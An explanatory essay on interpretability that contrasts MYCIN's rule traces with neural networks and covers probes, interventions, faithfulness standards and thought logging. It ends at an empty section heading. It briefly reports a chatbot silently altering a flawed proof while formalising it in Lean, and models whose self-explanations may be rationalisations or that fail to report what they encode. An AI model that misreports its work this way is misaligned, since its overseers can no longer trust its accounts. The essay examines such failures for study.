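# Reconstructing human-readable justifications from neural network internals

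## Why rule-based programs can show their reasoning and neural networks cannot

A neural network, such as the very large ones behind modern chatbots, is a program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic on long lists of numbers. People who rely on a program often want its reasons as well as its answer. Some older artificial intelligence programs could supply something close to reasons, because they applied explicit rules and could print the ones they had used. A neural network has no such rules to print. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of trained networks, that designers choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Some of the research they survey tries to recover a justification, meaning a set of statements that supports the network's conclusion, from the numbers.

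### A program that could print its rules

MYCIN, a program from Stanford University in the 1970s, advised physicians on bacterial infections and the drugs to treat them with. Its medical knowledge came from experts and grew to about 500 rules. Three rules from a session in van Melle's *The Structure of the MYCIN System* form a chain (the wording here is simplified):

- Rule 090: if the infection and the identity of the organism are known, and the organism is causing significant disease, then the organism definitely requires therapy (1.0).
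- Rule 032: if the blood culture came from a sterile source, and the organism is not a contaminant (a stray microbe from outside the patient's blood), then there is strong evidence of significant disease (0.9).
- Rule 039: if the culture is a blood culture, the organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain laboratory stain), and the culture contains added penicillinase, an enzyme that breaks down penicillin, then there is weak evidence that the organism is a contaminant (0.4).

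The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). MYCIN worked through the chain from the top. To establish which organisms required therapy, it retrieved the rules with conclusions about that, including Rule 090. One condition of Rule 090 was significant disease, which led to Rule 032. A condition of Rule 032 concerned contamination, which led to Rule 039. Rule 039 depended on a fact about penicillinase that no rule could deduce, so MYCIN asked the physician.

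Instead of answering, the physician could type WHY. MYCIN then displayed Rule 039 in English and separated the conditions it had already established (blood, gram-positive) from the one still open. A second WHY displayed Rule 032 and a third displayed Rule 090, completing the line of reasoning from penicillinase to treatment. The HOW command worked in the other direction and showed how MYCIN had established a condition. When the physician typed HOW about the organism's identity, MYCIN reported that the physician had been unsure at question 9, and that it had then used Rule 084 to conclude group A streptococcus with a certainty of only 0.29.

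Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe the record behind these answers in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. During a consultation, MYCIN built a history tree in which each node held a goal, the rules tried for it, and whether each rule had succeeded or why it had failed. WHY moves up the tree and HOW moves down. The program could also explain why it had not done something. In another of van Melle's examples, a user asks why MYCIN ruled out streptococcus, and the program cites Rule 033, which it never tried because the organism was already known not to be spherical.

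Each MYCIN rule was executable code built from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function had a template for translating it into English. The sentence on the physician's screen was therefore a translation of the code that had run. A symbolic reasoning trace is a record of the explicit rules or inference steps that a program applied to reach its answer. MYCIN's traces left out why the rules were medically sound, but readers could be sure that the program had used the rules shown.

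The commands began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, the project's retrospective, Edward Shortliffe first added a command that displayed the current rule as raw code. The group saw that an English version would be useful to physicians, and Randall Davis developed it into WHY and added HOW. In a later survey, 200 physicians rated good explanations as the most important requirement for a program of this kind.

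### A network small enough to run by hand

A neural network consists of units. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and passes on the sum. In many networks, the unit replaces a negative sum with zero before passing it on. Weights can also be negative, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the sending unit inhibiting the receiving one. Units that work side by side form a layer, and a layer between the input and the output is called a hidden layer.

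Cinar and Gaussier (2020), in *Multilayer Perceptrons (MLP)*, teach with a tiny example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output, and it should output 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. With x₁ and x₂ for the inputs, the network is:

first hidden unit = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

second hidden unit = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

output = first hidden unit − 2 × second hidden unit

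Suppose both inputs are 1. The first hidden unit computes 1 + 1 = 2, and the second computes 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. The output is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, which is correct because the output should be 1 only when exactly one input is on. This arithmetic is the complete record of the run. The list of numbers that a network produces at one layer for one piece of input is called an activation, so the hidden layer's activation here is (2, 1).

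A person can make sense of these numbers. The first hidden unit counts how many inputs are on, the second responds only when both are, and the output unit uses the second to cancel the first. The network therefore checks for "at least one, but not both". The record doesn't contain that description; someone who knew what the network was for worked it out by looking at the weights and trying the possible inputs.

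It is also not the only sentence that fits the answers. Here is a different network for the same task, with some negative weights:

first hidden unit = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

second hidden unit = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

output = first hidden unit + second hidden unit

| Inputs | Hidden activation, first network | Hidden activation, second network | Output of either network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
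| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The second network checks for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". This is logically equivalent to "at least one, but not both", so the two networks give the same answers, but they compute them by different steps. An account that justifies the output equally well in both cases can correctly describe how one network works and be wrong about the other.

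### The same arithmetic in a language model

The weights in this example were picked by hand. Training sets the weights of a real network through a very large number of small adjustments that reduce its errors on example data, and it has far too many weights for anyone to inspect.

Most current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and begins by swapping each token for a list of numbers. Each layer takes in these lists, computes something from them and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. If one leaves out a rescaling step, the stream at a given token after layer n is

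hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

where h₀ is the token's starting list. Each a is the output of a layer's attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and each m is the output of a further block of units that handles every token separately. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the stream into a score for every token that could come next.

The residual stream holds a list of numbers for each token, which has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. With 10,000 numbers at each of 96 layers, the depth of GPT-3 (2020), the stream alone contains nearly a million numbers per token. The stream is also a bottleneck. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the layers so far contain about 100 times as many units as the list has numbers to carry their results.

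When a conventional program fails, a programmer can print a stack trace, the list of function calls that led to the failure, and use it to look for the faulty line. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) observe in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* that developers of language models have no equivalent. Developers instead train the model further or reword the prompt, which tends to fix particular failures without addressing the cause.

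### Why a single number rarely stands for a single concept

MYCIN had a named slot for the result of the gram stain, but a single position in the list usually doesn't stand for a concept such as "plural" or "animal". Hinton (1986) had already described the alternative, a distributed representation, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things.

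One reason is that the choice of coordinates can be arbitrary. Solinsky and Pakhomov imagine a system in which (1, 0, 0) stands for "noun", (0, 1, 0) for "singular" and (0, 0, 1) for "animal". The word "dog" is then (1, 1, 1), which is easy to read. The same system could instead use (0.5, −3, 2) for "noun", (1.5, 7, 4) for "singular" and (6, −2.5, 1) for "animal", and its outward behaviour would be exactly the same if the later weights were adjusted to match. "Dog" would then be (8, 1.5, 7). Removing "singular" would give (6.5, −5.5, 3), so changing one concept changes all three numbers. The residual stream's coordinates can be changed in this way. In the hidden layers, where units cut off negative sums, individual positions matter more, and some concepts do settle on single units, but far from all of them.

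Another reason, according to the leading hypothesis, is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has units. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) shows how concepts could share units by fitting three colours into two numbers. Red is (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), three arrows spread evenly around a circle. The encoding multiplies each arrow by the amount of that colour and adds the results. Each number now depends on more than one colour, so different mixtures can have the same encoding. A dark red (one third red alone) comes out as (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon made of full red with two thirds green and two thirds blue. White comes out as (0, 0), the same as black. This ambiguity disappears if no more than two of the three colours are ever present at once.

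So sharing works when only a few concepts are active at a time, which seems true of language, since most sentences have nothing to do with most subjects. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a version of this. If the arrows are spread as evenly as possible, a simple calculation finds exactly which concepts are present, whatever the combination, as long as the number present is no more than roughly the square root of the number of units. For 10,000 units, that limit is on the order of a hundred concepts. This kind of sharing is called superposition. In the small trained networks of *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), it produced some units with one clear meaning and others with several.

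Units with several meanings do occur in practice. In an image classifier that Solinsky and Pakhomov cite, one unit responded strongly to both lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall ground-walking birds. It is less certain that superposition is the cause. Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models, partly because units can acquire several meanings even when there are enough units for each meaning to have its own. Some of the apparent mixing of meanings may also come from how researchers measure it. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026), which used ambiguous words, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated supposedly many-meaning units shared a word form. For example, a unit that responds to "bank" in both senses may be tracking the spelling.

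### What would count as recovering the reasons

Nearly all the work on this problem involves two tools, probes and interventions. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to tell from a network's activations whether a concept is present. In an intervention, researchers deliberately change an internal state and observe the effect on the output.

The hand-run networks show why people need both probes and interventions. When exactly one input is on in the second network, a probe could tell which one from the hidden activation, which is (1, 0) in one case and (0, 1) in the other. But the output unit only adds the two numbers, so swapping them doesn't change the output, and the answer doesn't depend on which input is on. In the first network, with both inputs on, setting the second hidden unit to 0 changes the output from 0 to 2, so that unit did affect the answer. *Causality is Key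 for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same distinction for research on large models, saying that probing gives evidence of association and that claims about causes need interventions.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found this gap in Pythia-70M, a small language model. After a phrase such as "the men in the park", the model favours plural verbs like "are". When they removed components of the activation that went with plural nouns, the model produced singular verbs instead. Other components also marked plural nouns, but altering them had no effect on the verb. A list of everything detectable about "men" would have mixed the two kinds together.

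Grammatical number is an easy case because linguists already had a name for it. Some of the concepts a network computes with may have no natural description in human language, as Barez and colleagues note. Researchers can easily produce readable sentences by fitting rules to a network's answers, asking a language model to write out its reasoning, or training a second model to describe activations in words. With MYCIN, anyone who doubted an explanation could check it against the history tree. A network leaves only numbers, so researchers would have to establish what must be recovered from them to count as the network's reasons, and how to tell whether the recovery is right.

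## Trace, justification and explanation are different things

Before trying to recover a network's reasons, a researcher has to decide which question the reasons should answer. Doctors avoid giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children, and the program MYCIN had a rule against it. "Why no tetracycline?" can be a question about medicine or about a computer. Facts about children's bones and teeth explain why the drug is a bad choice, while facts about rules and code explain why MYCIN left it off the list for a particular patient. Valentino's *Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations* sets out the philosophical terms for this distinction. The explanandum is the phenomenon that needs explaining, and the explanans is the set of statements that explains it. The tetracycline question has two possible explananda, and a good explanans for one can be useless for the other.

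### Three definitions

- A **trace** is a record of a program's steps. It is correct if the program really carried them out, even if every step was foolish.
- A **justification** is a set of supporting statements. It is good if the statements are true and make the conclusion certain or likely. How anyone reached the conclusion doesn't matter.
- A **process explanation** is an account of what in the system caused the output. It is correct if those things really contributed, which researchers can check with interventions.

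For a while, many philosophers treated explanation as a kind of justification. In the model that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948, explaining an event means deriving it logically from general laws and the starting conditions. In a well-known counterexample, someone calculates the height of a flagpole from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun. The calculation is an excellent reason to believe the result, but the shadow isn't why the pole is that tall. Wesley Salmon and others concluded that an explanation has to cite causes or mechanisms, as a process explanation does.

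### Rules without their reasons

William Clancey joined the MYCIN project in January 1975. By April he had written an essay about why the tetracycline rule was so hard to understand, as Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*. The rule itself is short: if the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The reasoning behind it is longer, and Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, lays it out as a chain:

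tetracycline in a young child → the drug settles in growing bones → the teeth discolour → this is an undesirable change to the body → don't give the drug

MYCIN contained only the two ends of this chain, so a physician who typed WHY as often as the program allowed would never learn about the blackened teeth. Wallis and Shortliffe give another example. MYCIN had a rule for combining the antibiotic carbenicillin with a second type of drug, but the rule omitted the reason for combining them, which is that the two drugs reinforce each other.

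The gap mattered more once Clancey built GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't justify rules they believed and followed, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't reporting steps they had taken. An experienced doctor doesn't need to repeat the steps from tetracycline to stained teeth, because they are the same for every patient, so even a more detailed trace of the doctor's thinking would have lacked the justification.

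According to Clancey, the certainty factors in MYCIN's causal rules reflected both the evidence for a diagnosis and how important it was to keep that diagnosis in mind when choosing treatment. A dangerous but unlikely infection could therefore get a higher number than the evidence supported, and someone reading the trace could mistake a factor of 0.4 for a measure of evidence alone.

MYCIN also shows that a process can be explained without being justified. The program might ask whether a patient was an alcoholic before asking about steroids. It did so because it tried the relevant rules in numerical order, and the numbers reflected only the order in which people had entered the rules. This fully explains the order of the questions, but there was no medical reason for it. Within a single rule, a physician might deliberately have put "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial"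 as a sensible way to narrow the possibilities, but MYCIN had no record of that strategy and couldn't explain it.

William Swartout's XPLAIN, also from 1983, was an attempt to keep the missing reasons by changing how people build such programs. Its test case was a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. The builders gave XPLAIN medical facts, mostly about what causes what, and general principles, such as lowering the dose when a finding makes the drug more dangerous. An automatic programmer combined these into working code and stored a record of how it did so. If a user asked why the program needed the patient's potassium level, XPLAIN could answer that digitalis and low potassium both make the heart more likely to fire on its own, that this can lead to a deadly rhythm, and that the program therefore reduces the dose when potassium is low. This answer came from the stored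 record, which an ordinary trace of the running program doesn't include.

XPLAIN moved the problem down a level, because its facts and principles had no reasons attached. Clancey had noticed that asking for reasons has no natural end. Someone who learns that tetracycline settles in bone can ask which molecules are involved, and a few questions later be asking about chemical bonding. In practice, people stop when the explanation reaches something familiar, such as a child not wanting black teeth.

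In the 1970s, the group saw these reasons as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, Clancey saw them as design rationales written after the fact, which help later readers understand why someone wrote a rule and improve the rule, but don't prove it correct.

### A proof without the search behind it

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, and not as a conventional paper. A small program called the kernel tests whether each step follows from basic axioms. *Why mathematicians must rely on machines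 to check new results*, in Hindustan Times, points out that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-written Lean code needs tests before anyone relies on it. One danger is that the code proves a different theorem from the one announced. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the code for that proof stated the right theorem, and that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof within a day.

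A justification can hardly be stronger than this, yet the code doesn't record how Claude found the argument. The proof lists the steps of the argument, which the kernel goes through when it checks the proof. Claude may have gone through quite different steps to find it, including failed attempts, guesses and analogies that left no mark on the result. The difference is easy to miss because a Lean proof, like a MYCIN trace, is a list of inference steps.

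OpenAI's release of ten solved problems in August 2026 shows the separation clearly. According to the company's announcement, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a model found the solutions, people used the model to prepare manuscripts, and the model then converted each argument into Lean. OpenAI also released the model's narration of its thinking for each problem. Such a narration is at least about the search, though it may be a rationalisation, an account that supports an output without describing how it came about. Such material is scarce. OpenAI's much larger release in October contained 372 groups of related results, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of them.

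A checked proof may not even match the written proof published alongside it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the theorem that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave a chatbot a bad proof, based on the factorisation p(x) = (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The factorisation is wrong: at x = 0 it gives −1, but p(0) is 1. The chatbot silently used the correct one,

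p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1),

where the square can't be negative and x + 1 can't be negative in the given range. Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took this as a check of the original argument would have been misled, although the theorem is true.

The same article discusses OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in a finite time. One estimate in the written paper requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest estimate in the Lean code requires five because the code sums a different series. Another estimate differs in both the bound and the argument for it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the paper is wrong, only that the Lean code doesn't verify it. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with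 two distinct proofs. If so, the theorem has two justifications, and neither is a record of the models' search for a proof.

Some mathematicians want that record. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argues that the debate has focused on whether AI proofs are correct or understandable and has neglected how the companies got them. He proposes that mathematicians borrow a rule from experimental science and require anyone who uses AI agents to describe exactly what the agents were given and when. He argues that this would let others use the same methods and help settle who deserves credit. He isn't worried that the proofs are false, and a better proof wouldn't provide the record he wants.

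### Discovery, justification and explanations built on purpose

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach drew this distinction in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery is how a person arrives at an idea, and the context of justification is how they defend it to others. One of his examples was the difference between how a mathematician finds a theorem and how they present it. Reichenbach left discovery to psychologists and wanted the theory of knowledge to study what he called rational reconstructions, which replace the untidy original thinking with a chain of justifiable steps. He still required a reconstruction to correspond to the actual thinking in some way.

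Whether the context of justification is enough depends on what the reader wants to do. Someone who only wants to know whether to believe a theorem can ignore where it came from. But someone who has seen a medical program make one correct diagnosis, and wants to know whether to trust the next, needs to know how the program reached the first one. It may have relied on something that happened to work for this patient, such as which hospital took the scan, and a sound medical argument for the diagnosis wouldn't reveal that.

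Michael Wick and William Thompson nevertheless argued in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation* (1992) that programs should deliberately separate the two. Human experts often solve a problem by one route and, with hindsight, explain it by a more direct one. Wick and Thompson built a program called Rex to do the same for an expert system that diagnosed problems with concrete dams. After the expert system reached a conclusion, Rex searched a separate body of knowledge for a good path to it from the evidence. This didn't have to be the path the expert system had followed. In one case the conclusion was that soil had eroded from under a dam, and the explanation ran from the erosion to broken drainage pipes, then to slow drainage and high water pressure beneath the dam.

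Rex's explanations were much more readable than a trace. An engineer at a dam wants an argument about water and soil, and would have little use for a list of the rules that the program tried and abandoned. But Rex could hide a fault. If the expert system had reached the right conclusion through a bad rule, Rex could still have found a plausible argument for that conclusion, and the engineer would have had no reason to suspect the rule. Wick and Thompson were open about the separation between the explanation and the system's reasoning process, and treated its degree as a design choice. When a language model explains its own answers, nobody has chosen how far the explanation departs from the process, and the reader can't easily tell.

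### Standards for judging an account

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg distinguish between faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches the process that produced the output, and plausibility, which is how convincing it is to a human reader. They warn against measuring faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right, because people can't see the process and can only judge plausibility. They also argue for treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read will leave something out.

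Clancey gives an example of an explanation that is plausible and useful but false. Medical students long learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis because bacteria eat glucose. Biologists have since discredited this explanation, but it is still a good way to remember the rule, because the rule works.

Many tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out. The two small networks from the previous section are a counterexample, since they give the same four answers by different steps. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025) propose a stricter standard than fidelity, which compares only outputs. Under their standard, an explanation should imply what the network's intermediate states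 are at each layer, and it is faithful to the extent that the real states match.

The next two standards concern how much an account includes. It is **complete** if it contains everything that contributed to the output, and **minimal** if it contains nothing that didn't. Kevin Wang and colleagues turned these into tests in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Write M for all the model's components, C for the ones in the proposed explanation, and F for how well the model does the task when only certain components are working. The explanation is complete if, for every set K of components in C,

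F(C without K) ≈ F(M without K)

Disabling the same components should do the same damage to the explanation as to the whole model. The explanation is minimal if removing each component in C makes a clear difference to F, either on its own or after some of the others are disabled.

So many combinations need testing because networks can have backup components. In GPT-2 small, a few components copy the name "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues disabled them, other components took over much of the job. An explanation that left out these backups would have been incomplete. It would have accounted for the model's normal answers but wrongly predicted that performance would collapse when the first components were disabled.

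**Predictability**, the last standard, is whether a reader can use the account to predict what the system will do on new inputs. Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested this in 2020 by having people guess a model's outputs with and without explanations. Most explanation methods gave no clear benefit, and people's ratings of the explanations didn't indicate which ones would help. An account can also predict well for the wrong reason. Researchers often label a pattern inside a network and then test whether the label predicts when the pattern will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) notes that a label can pass this test by describing something that only tends to occur alongside what the pattern does, and that such a label may fail when the data change.

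Philosophers of science have longer lists of what makes an explanation good. Valentino includes simplicity, fit with existing knowledge and being "hard to vary", which means that changing the explanation's details would make it work less well. In a companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi make a similar case for virtues such as simplicity and unification. These virtues can help someone choose between accounts that fit the evidence equally well, but a simple account of a network can still be false.

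### One answer, five accounts

The first small network from the previous section is simple enough to try all of this on. With both inputs at 1, its hidden activation is (2, 1) and its output is 0. Here are five accounts of that answer:

| Account | Faithful | Complete | Minimal | Predicts the other three outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The inputs match, and only different inputs should give 1. | Contains no steps | No | Doesn't apply | Yes |
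| B. Each hidden unit looks for one input on without the other, and neither found it. | No | No | Doesn't apply | Yes |
| C. The second hidden unit responded to both inputs being on, and this lowered the output. | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| D. The first hidden unit counts the inputs that are on, the second gives 1 only if both are on, and the output is the first minus twice the second. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
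| E. The same as D, plus the fact that the first hidden unit replaces a negative sum with zero. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Account A is a good justification and probably the most plausible of the five, but it would be equally true of any network that does this task, so it provides no information about this one in particular.

Account B describes the other network. It sounds as technical as D and predicts every output correctly, so testing inputs and outputs would not show that it is wrong. The hidden activation shows this, because the hidden units gave (2, 1) and would have given (0, 0) if B were right.

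Account C is true but incomplete. A reader who relied on it alone would expect the output to be high whenever the second hidden unit outputs 0, and would get the answer for (0, 0) wrong. The extra fact in account E is also true, but with inputs of 0 or 1 the first unit's sum is never negative, so the replacement never happens.

Whether an account is complete also depends on how much it has to cover. The second hidden unit also replaces negative sums with zero. When both inputs are on, its sum is 1 and the replacement changes nothing, so an account of that one run can omit it. When both inputs are off, the sum is −1, and without the replacement the output would be 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2 instead of 0. An account of all four answers therefore has to include the replacement. D includes it, because in D the second unit gives 1 only if both inputs are on and 0 otherwise.

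## When an internal state counts as a belief or a reason

Activations are numbers and justifications consist of statements, so recovering a justification from activations requires assuming that some of the numbers are about something. Even in the small network above, describing the second hidden unit as a detector for "both inputs are on" gives a meaning to the number 1, which can be checked on all four possible inputs. For a language model, a recovered justification might be "the patient is seven, so tetracycline is unsuitable". This is a correct process explanation only if some internal state stood for the patient's age, the model treated that age as a fact, and the state helped to produce the conclusion.

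### Attitudes and thought logs

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such states propositional attitudes. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside". An attitude is a way of relating to a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, supposing it for the sake of argument, or giving it a certain probability (a credence). Attitudes can be active or stored. In a neural network, active ones would be in the activations and stored ones in the weights.

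A list of active concepts would not be enough to recover attitudes. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either. A system might represent that lenders often refuse loans to a certain group because it believes this happens, or because this is one of its goals.

Chalmers proposes that researchers try to build thought logging systems, which would take the computational facts about an AI system and list its attitudes over time. A tiny log for a chess program might contain:

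- Goal: win this game.
- Judgement (credence 0.8): moving the queen to f8 will win.
- Goal: move the queen to f8.
- Action: move the queen to f8.

No log could be complete, because anyone who believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q. A practical log would have to include only active or important attitudes.

Reason logging would add links from earlier attitudes to the later ones they helped to form. In the chess log, links would run from the goal of winning and the judgement about the queen to the goal of moving it. Without the links, the same four lines could describe a program that estimated its chances correctly but took the move from a table of stored positions. Attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal features influence one another on one prompt, are an attempt to draw such links. Trained decoders, which describe activations in words, are a step towards producing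 the log entries. Chalmers expects the whole project to take decades.

### Information and use

Philosophers have many theories of what gives a mental state its content. According to Chalmers, most of them rely on one or both of these principles:

- **Information:** a state represents something if it correlates with that thing under the relevant conditions, such as those in which the system learned.
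- **Use:** a state represents something if it drives processing and behaviour directed at that thing.

Suppose a unit in a network becomes active for pictures of cats and rarely otherwise. The information principle implies that the unit represents cats. If amplifying it makes the network produce text about cats, the use principle implies the same. Chalmers describes a real case of this agreement in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Text and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge activated one internal feature, and when researchers amplified that feature, the model's output kept returning to the bridge.

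The agreement wasn't perfect, since other bridges could also activate the feature. Likewise, a fox might activate the cat unit. Either the unit misrepresents the fox as a cat, or it represents "cat or fox". The phrase "under the relevant conditions" is meant to decide between these interpretations. If the unit tracked cats during training and the training pictures contained no foxes, then its activation by a fox is an error. Without some such standard, a state could never misrepresent anything, because whatever activated it would be part of its content.

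Addition is harder for the information principle because, unlike a cat, it isn't an object that appears in pictures or that sentences describe. A state might correlate with plus signs, but these also appear in blood groups and phone numbers. The use principle does better, because it counts a state as representing addition if the state leads from 2 and 3 to 5, from 4 and 9 to 13, and so on. But researchers can only test a finite number of sums. The philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a function that matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. Tests on numbers below 57 can't distinguish a state that represents this function from one that represents addition. Chalmers accepts that use often leaves such questions open and notes that philosophers increasingly combine the two principles.

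### What probing and causal tracing miss

A probe learns which activations occur when a proposition is true, so probing relies on the information that activations carry. Belinda Li and colleagues (2021), whose work Chalmers discusses, used probes to decode propositions such as "the chest contains the key" from a model that had read about a miniature world. Feng and colleagues (2024) went further and assembled propositions from parts. One probe found people's names, another found countries, and a third matched the names to the countries, producing propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

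These results don't establish that the model used what the probe found. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), probes on an agent in a grid world detected with 100% accuracy whether it had a key and whether a door was open. After the agent had reasoned about what to do, accuracy fell to 89.5% for the key and 88.6% for the door. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that either fact affected the agent's next move. *Represented but misread* (2026) cites evidence that models encode whether they wrote a given text but fail to report it. Someone who recovered "I wrote this" from the activations and gave it as a reason for the model's answer would be wrong about how the model produced that answer.

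A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model was good enough at choosing between two actions, but a probe for information relevant to the choice reached an accuracy of only 0.020. A baseline that used seven text features and the model's observed choice, but no activations, reached 0.195. A follow-up test showed that the probe's design made it insensitive to the labels it was supposed to learn, so its failure didn't prove that the information was missing.

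Causal tracing relies on how a model uses its internal states. In Chalmers's main example, Meng and colleagues (2022) studied how the language model GPT-J completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ran the model normally and saved its activations. Then they ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer answered "Paris". They put the saved activations back at different places in the corrupted run to see which ones restored the answer. Apart from the last layer before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. Researchers can also edit such a layer so that the model answers "Rome". The edited model then also advises people to fly to Rome to see the tower.

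This method shows what an activation causes but doesn't show what it correlates with. The middle layer might therefore store a fact about a tower, or only a tendency to follow some words with others. Later tests gave some evidence that it stores only the tendency. The edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and "cheese" and "fromage" were handled quite separately. Causal tracing also works on one fact at a time, which the researcher has to choose in advance, so it can't produce a log of unexpected thoughts.

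Researchers can apply both principles to the same state. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello and used probes to read the positions of black and white pieces from its activations. When they changed an activation from "black on e4" to "white on e4", the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is much better evidence that the network represented the board than the probe or the change in moves alone.

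### Interpreting from all the facts or from behaviour

Philosophers were asking how to interpret an unfamiliar system long before language models existed. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including the charge of every particle in him, his whole history, and what he would do in other circumstances. The problem is to work out from these facts what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis was less interested in how anyone could do this in practice than in how the physical facts determine the answer.

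Donald Davidson's interpreter has only the speakers' behaviour and surroundings as evidence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* gives the example of speakers who accept the sentence "Gavagai!" as true whenever they can see a rabbit. The interpreter concludes that the sentence means there is a rabbit, but this only follows if the speakers believe that there is one. The interpreter therefore has to start by assuming that the speakers reason logically and mostly believe what the interpreter would believe in their place. Philosophers call this the principle of charity.

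Lewis also used charity, and required that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. His preferred method started from Karl's behaviour and the evidence Karl had met in his life, and made little use of the details of his brain. Such physical details matter more in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where Lewis discusses a mass-produced calculator. A certain hardware state means that register 17 contains 6099241494, because of the causal role that state normally has in calculators of that model. A defective calculator in the same state still has that number in the register, even though the state no longer has its normal role.

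People who study neural networks are closer to Lewis's position than to Davidson's, because they can read every weight and activation and rerun the network with changes. This access matters because behaviour alone can't distinguish the two small networks above. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) raises a similar problem for language models, since a model with incorrect beliefs can make the same choices as one with correct beliefs.

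Behaviour can still support quite precise predictions. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas, including screening patients for kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet at certain odds. Smolin and Wilder then looked for a single number per case that would predict the model's answers, which they interpreted as its degree of belief. For the most capable models, the number ranked held-out answers correctly about 80–95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

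In the same study, two models wrote out some reasoning before giving a probability. About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case depended on which reasoning it happened to write. A belief can therefore belong to one run of a model rather than to the model in general, so an explanation of a particular answer has to draw on the run that produced it.

### Neurons as reasons

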